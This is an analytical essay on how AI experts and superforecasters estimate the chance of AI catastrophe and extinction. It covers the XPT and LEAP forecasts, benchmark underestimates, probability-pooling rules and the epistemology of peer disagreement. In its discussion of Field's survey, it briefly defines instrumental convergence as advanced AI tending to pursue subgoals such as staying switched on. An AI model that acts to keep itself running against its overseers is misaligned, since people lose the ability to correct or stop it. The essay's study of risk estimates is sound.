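Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote that feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts is slow and that there are no good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants scored higher the more accurately they predicted both the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts. The hope is that someone who thinks clearly about a question can also predict what other careful people will conclude.

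Superforecasters did better than AI experts on these scores, and within each group the people with higher scores gave lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe and extinction. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, which is much closer to the superforecasters' 2.13% than to the 12% given by AI experts as a whole.

However, the superforecasters excelled mainly at predicting one another's forecasts, and were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know how their colleagues think.

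That doesn't explain why the best-scoring experts gave low estimates too. This may be because people tend to assume others agree with them. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%, and assumes everyone else does too, will score well because 3% lies between the two medians she has to guess. An expert who likewise assumes everyone shares her estimate of 40% will be far off on both. The first expert would score higher even if 40% were the right answer. Although there are only four AI outcomes, they deserve more weight than these scores because they can be used to check forecasts against what happened.

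### Forecasts made since 2025

The XPT's forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. It chose the experts for their standing in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, not specifically for work on AI risk.

In the 2025 waves the two groups mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts usually expected more progress. Some of the differences were small. In the fourth wave, from November and December, the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 86. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats that gap as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

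The experts still underestimated AI progress considerably. In the same wave, their median forecast was that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had expected. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers.

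In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

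Specialists also made some very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

Todd has a stake in the argument, having written in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the review also criticizes Todd's own forecasts, including one that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The actual score was 94% by September. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now, so the skeptics' expectation that the wider economy would change slowly has held up so far.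 The underestimates were about what AI can do and how much its makers earn.

People who worry a lot about AI have a better record on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better than humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. They underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test (62%, when it scored 82%) and the annualized revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion, when it was $30.4 billion).

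Within this group, people who expected AI of that kind by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. One reason may be that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think those scores are weak evidence of how soon AI will replace human workers.

### The superforecasters catch up

Superforecasters have moved closer to experts on AI's impact since the panel began. In its first wave, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, and the rise of humans is a 10. LEAP repeated the question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average expert's answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the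 gap from 0.36 to 0.17. The comparison covers only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so a change in the panel's membership can't explain the smaller gap.

On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The table gives the medians from the eighth wave and from the ninth, in May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes:

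| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI can do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

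LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. It requires a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The years in the table assume that most of the panel will eventually agree that such a system exists. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of this happening by 2050 at only about 40%.

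This kind of wording is easy to misread. In its account of an earlier wave, the institute reported panelists' predictions of how the panel would vote as if they were probabilities, and had to correct it after critics noticed.

The 62% and 70% might look like agreement about the danger. But an accident that kills 50 people is very different from one that kills 800 million, and the XPT's two groups disagreed about disasters of the second kind. LEAP asked about those too, defining an AI catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians:

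| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Without the superforecasters' answers, it is unclear whether their estimates of the chance of catastrophe have risen along with their expectations of progress.

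LEAP's experts are less worried than the XPT's were. Even if progress is rapid, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without assuming any particular speed. If progress is slow, they put it at 2%, about what the superforecasters said in 2022. This fits the suspicion that the XPT recruited unusually worried experts. Some of the agreement in LEAP may therefore come from asking different experts rather than from anyone changing their mind.

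### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next batch of XPT questions will get answers in 2030. The AI questions include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research and development, the share of American GDP from software and information services, and labor force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Other questions cover global temperature, green hydrogen, carbon capture, solar and wind power, deadly disease outbreaks and the use of nuclear weapons.

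One AI question is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, because the experts also thought a yes was unlikely.

The same problem affects the forecasts of extinction. If AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 2100, that will favor the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only about 1.03 to 1.

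## Whether either side should move, and how far

Suppose that a typical superforecaster and a typical AI expert from the XPT count each other as peers. On the equal weight view, they should then meet somewhere between 0.38% and 3%. Two common compromises are to average the probabilities and to average the log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and averaging two log odds amounts to multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

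√(0.03093 × 0.003814) ≈ 0.0109, or a probability of 1.07%

| Medians | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| XPT: 3% and 0.38% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| Adversarial collaboration: 20% and 0.12% | 10.06% | 1.70% |

The choice between the two compromises makes little difference in the XPT, but in the adversarial collaboration one gives a probability six times as high as the other. A concerned participant at 20% would halve her estimate under one and cut it to a twelfth under the other.

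When people average probabilities, the higher figure almost entirely determines the result, however confident the skeptics are. If the skeptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the average would have dropped only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the average of the log odds would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.05%. Averaging log odds lets the skeptics lower the result as far as they like by adding zeros to their estimate. This is a serious weakness here, because the public's estimates of extinction risk changed about a millionfold depending on how the institute asked for them.

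### What the pooling rules assume

Philosophers and statisticians call these *pooling* rules. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that averaging probabilities is a fair way to represent a group's opinions but a poor way to use its evidence. When everyone has the same information, they prefer to average log odds, partly because this gives the same result whether people learn something new before or after they combine their views.

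For example, suppose both sides of the adversarial collaboration learn of evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. If they update separately, 20% becomes 71% and 0.12% becomes 1.2%, and the average is 36%. If they average first and then update, they get 53%. If they average log odds instead of probabilities, they get 15% in either order.

This doesn't obviously count against averaging probabilities. The concerned participant thought the news more likely than the skeptic did, and averaging before updating in effect gives her view more weight for that reason. Averaging log odds with fixed weights makes no adjustment for who predicted the news better.

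Neither rule is right for people who have separate evidence, because two people with different reasons to worry should be more worried together than either was alone. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying in that case. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend a version that multiplies the two odds without taking the square root. Under a few fairly mild assumptions, it is the only rule that always leaves you with the same beliefs regardless of the order in which you consult your sources. It turns 40% and 80% into 73%, but it turns 3% and 0.38% into 0.012%, about one in 8,500, which is far below what either group believes.

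This happens because the formula treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so that even 3% counts as strong evidence against extinction. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't recommend it for every case, and nobody would sensibly start at 50% here. If both groups had started from some other shared figure and then gathered entirely separate evidence, the combined answer would depend heavily on that figure:

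| Shared starting point | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 1.15% |
| 10% | 0.11% |

If both groups had started at 0.1%, each would have found evidence that raised its estimate, and their combined evidence would justify an estimate of 10.5%.

The real groups had discussed the same arguments for months, so much of their evidence overlapped, but they had different starting points. In another paper, *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg raise the problem that averaging log odds with someone means taking on part of their starting point as well as their evidence, when you may want only the evidence. A superforecaster might well want to learn what an AI expert knows about language models without adopting the expert's view that smarter species tend to wipe out others.

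### Are the groups peers?

Answering the extinction question requires judging how capable AI will become, how governments and companies will react, and whether anything could kill the last few thousand people. AI experts know more about the technology, and superforecasters have a better record of predicting what governments do, but most people in either group know little about engineered diseases or nuclear weapons.

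One could give each group more weight on its own subject, but Dietrich and List warn that averaging probabilities with weights that vary from event to event can give results that break the laws of probability. It is safer to split the question into steps. If a typical superforecaster trusted the experts completely about the technology and became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, but kept her own view of what would happen next, she would move only to the 1% that superforecasters gave on that assumption, compared with the experts' 6%.

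The groups' different views of the world matter most for that remaining gap. Elga argues that people often don't count their opponents as peers in disputes of this sort. His example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

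One objection is that Ann should treat the whole cluster as a single disagreement and set it all aside. Elga replies that too little of her outlook would then remain for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's judgment. It would be like asking how much you would trust Jennifer Lopez if you set aside your belief that the Earth exists. In such a case, the equal weight view does not determine how much weight Ann should give Beth's opinion. But Elga adds that if Ann and Beth shared most of their political outlook and disagreed only about abortion and a few related issues, Ann might well have to give Beth's opinion significant weight.

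The XPT's groups seem closer to that milder case. They do disagree about more than AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* mentions the pace of change, how well humanity can coordinate and how resilient the world is. But they also have plenty of common ground. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described some of this in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there are data, at about 0.004%. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

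So the two groups can assess each other's judgment on many questions that have nothing to do with whether AI will kill everyone. Elga's argument gives them some excuse for not splitting the difference on how the world would cope with very powerful AI, but not for ignoring each other on the pace of AI progress or on how to turn evidence into probabilities. Where the equal weight view doesn't determine what they should believe, neither group is automatically entitled to its confidence.

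### Should the experts come down?

Superforecasters have shown that they can put accurate numbers on uncertain events. An AI researcher may understand the systems very well and still write 3% when a more practiced forecaster with the same evidence would write 0.3%. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on events that weren't very rare. Karger points out that if you ask people about events with a one-in-a-billion chance, almost none will happen, and you will never learn whether the person who said one in a million forecast better than the person who said 1%. Good calibration on elections is therefore only weak evidence of good calibration on extinction.

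Selection is a better reason for the experts to move. People who find the case for AI risk convincing are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a group of specialists would give high estimates even if the case were weak. However, Karger describes selection in the other direction. Three superforecasters turned down the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and would rather do crosswords or read. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they were too busy working on the problem.

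If selection is the problem, one remedy is to ask AI researchers who don't specialize in risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom only about 9% were safety researchers. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. Many didn't know the arguments, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried.

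This makes it harder to use ordinary AI researchers as neutral judges, since many of them haven't rejected the case after considering it. But the survey can't show that learning the arguments makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the arguments. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

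Another reason for the experts to lower their estimates is that their case rests on long theoretical arguments, which can fail at any step. The usual reply is that even if this particular argument fails, AI could cause a disaster in some other way. That is correct, but it supports a vaguer worry than the one the experts argued for.

According to Karger, the experts' median fell during the tournament, from 6% in the first private forecasts to 3% at the end. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, so they moved away from the experts. Karger puts little weight on this partial convergence because other things were going on at the time, including news about AI safety. Enough experts dropped out that this could also have affected their median.

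### Should the superforecasters go up?

Some reasons for superforecasters to move concern what they don't know. Most of them don't work on AI, they underestimated its progress by more than the experts did, and there is no good base rate for what happens when a species builds something smarter than itself. One reply is that knowing how to train a language model doesn't tell you whether governments would shut down a dangerous one. Another is that the lack of a base rate doesn't favor the experts' 3% over any other number.

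A simple calculation gives them a stronger reason. Suppose a skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thinks there's some chance that the concerned group has read the evidence correctly, in which case the right credence is 20%. If she gives that a 10% chance and otherwise stays at 0.12%, her overall credence should be:

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

That is about 17 times her original figure. For her overall credence to be 0.12%, she can give the concerned group at most a 0.6% chance of being right, even if she thinks there is no risk if they're wrong. That is a lot of confidence that they're wrong on such a complicated question, where she can't point to a record of being right. The XPT's superforecasters are in a better position, because their 0.38% allows up to a 13% chance that the experts' 3% is correct.

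The objection to this reasoning is that it would let anyone raise your estimate of any disaster by confidently naming a high probability, since you'd have to give everyone who predicts doom a small share of your credence. But you can give a stranger predicting doom on the street far less than 0.6% of your credence. It is much harder to justify giving so little to people who have studied the subject for years, whose arguments you can accurately restate and whose expectations about AI by 2100 are close to your own.

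### "Basically no update"

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 that superforecasters' views on AI risk should be "basically no update" for people who work on AI. Larsen gives four reasons for deferring to someone:

- They have a good record on exactly the subject in question.
- Their field strongly selects for people with correct beliefs, as mathematics does.
- They keep making arguments that you can see are correct.
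- They are much smarter than you and probably honest.

Larsen thinks superforecasters don't qualify on any of these grounds, because they have repeatedly underestimated AI, they are much less strongly selected than mathematicians, and being a superforecaster is no better a sign of intelligence than a perfect SAT score. The superforecasters Larsen had met seemed smart and reasonable but didn't know much about AI, and mostly argued that new technologies rarely cause extinction.

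One respondent argued that the question also involves regulation and how fast a technology spreads through the economy, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these areas. If experts are hard to identify, they said, you should be less sure of your own view as well as the experts'. The respondent agreed that the missed benchmarks count against superforecasters, but said someone would have to work out by how much. They also called Larsen's argument circular, because superforecasters disagree about what good reasoning about AI looks like, and Larsen was using one side's standard to dismiss the other. Larsen admitted relying on personal judgment of the superforecasters' arguments but denied that this was circular, since good arguments are a proper reason to defer to someone and you have to judge them somehow.

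Independence helps separate what is right in Larsen's case from what isn't. Larsen may use forecasts of benchmark scores and facts about how people become superforecasters, because you can check both without any opinion about extinction. But Larsen also marks superforecasters down for comparing AI to earlier technologies, when Larsen thinks the right comparison is to a new species. That relies on the disputed reasoning itself, and superforecasters could dismiss Larsen in the same way.

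Larsen's position fares better under Kelly's total evidence view, which allows you to think less of someone's judgment because their arguments are bad, as a student may after a term of listening to a classmate dodge objections. But this helps only if the arguments really are bad, and a skeptic who finds the safety researchers' arguments flimsy will feel just as entitled to ignore them. Kelly's view also doesn't support "basically no update". The lone mathematician with a sound proof had to take even her first critic somewhat seriously, and 89 superforecasters took part in the XPT. Because they talk to one another and use similar base rates, their forecasts are much weaker evidence than 89 independent opinions would be, but they are still some evidence.

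Some people who had worked with professional forecasters supported Larsen, saying that the forecasters they talked to didn't know the arguments for AI risk and didn't want to learn them. That may be true of many superforecasters, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration could list those arguments and still put the risk at 0.12%.

Giving the other side even a little weight can matter. If someone who puts the risk at 20% gives the skeptics a fifth of the weight, her estimate falls to 16% if she averages probabilities and to 8% if she averages log odds.

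### What an outsider should do

Most people who want to use these numbers belong to neither group. They shouldn't average the 20% and the 0.12%, because the organizers of the adversarial collaboration chose people who were far apart. The XPT is a better place to start, and equal weights there give between 1.07% and 1.69%. If you weight the experts 74 to 26, as their better record on AI might suggest, you get 1.8% or 2.3%, depending on the averaging rule. That weighting is generous to the experts, because the record covers only AI's abilities. Somewhere between 1% and 2% is a reasonable guess for someone with no other information.

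Karger is wary of even this much. Both groups could be wrong in the same direction, in which case the true risk lies outside the range of their estimates, and Karger's own strongly held beliefs about the risks didn't change much after the tournament. The advice in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris is to try both groups' numbers in any decision. With a world population of 8 billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million. A cheap precaution may be worth taking at either figure. If your decision changes between the two, it depends on a number nobody can determine.

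Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, argues for a strong form of *epistemic modesty*, on which your own opinion should count for no more than any one peer's. This would apply even to an outsider who has studied the arguments and formed her own view. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, Beatrice is 40% sure, and they are equally good at identifying trees. An onlooker who knows only this should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, since neither has any better reason than the onlooker to favor either judgment.

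This works well for trees, but for AI risk the outsider first has to decide whose opinions to count, which Lewis admits can be hard. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would mostly have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew it was possible. To know which group to trust, you had to know that the question was about physics. Superforecasters and AI experts disagree in part about whether extinction by AI is more a question about AI or about forecasting.

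Lewis suggests checking which way people move when the groups talk to each other. The evidence on this is mixed. The experts' estimates of extinction risk fell during the XPT, but superforecasters have since moved toward experts on how large AI's impact will be.

Another problem with modesty is that if everyone practiced it, nobody would look for new arguments. It can also distort the group's view. If Charlie also looks at the tree and, like Beatrice, is 40% sure, the average of the three opinions is 53%. But Beatrice may have already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam. If Charlie then averages her 60% with Adam's 80% and his own 40%, he gets 60%, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice.

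Lewis's solution is to tell others the probability that seems right to you, but act on the one you reach after taking other people's views into account. A superforecaster could keep submitting 0.38% in tournaments while advising a government as if the risk were 1%. Larsen rejects most of this deference, but he also wants people to state their own views without adjusting them toward anyone else's.
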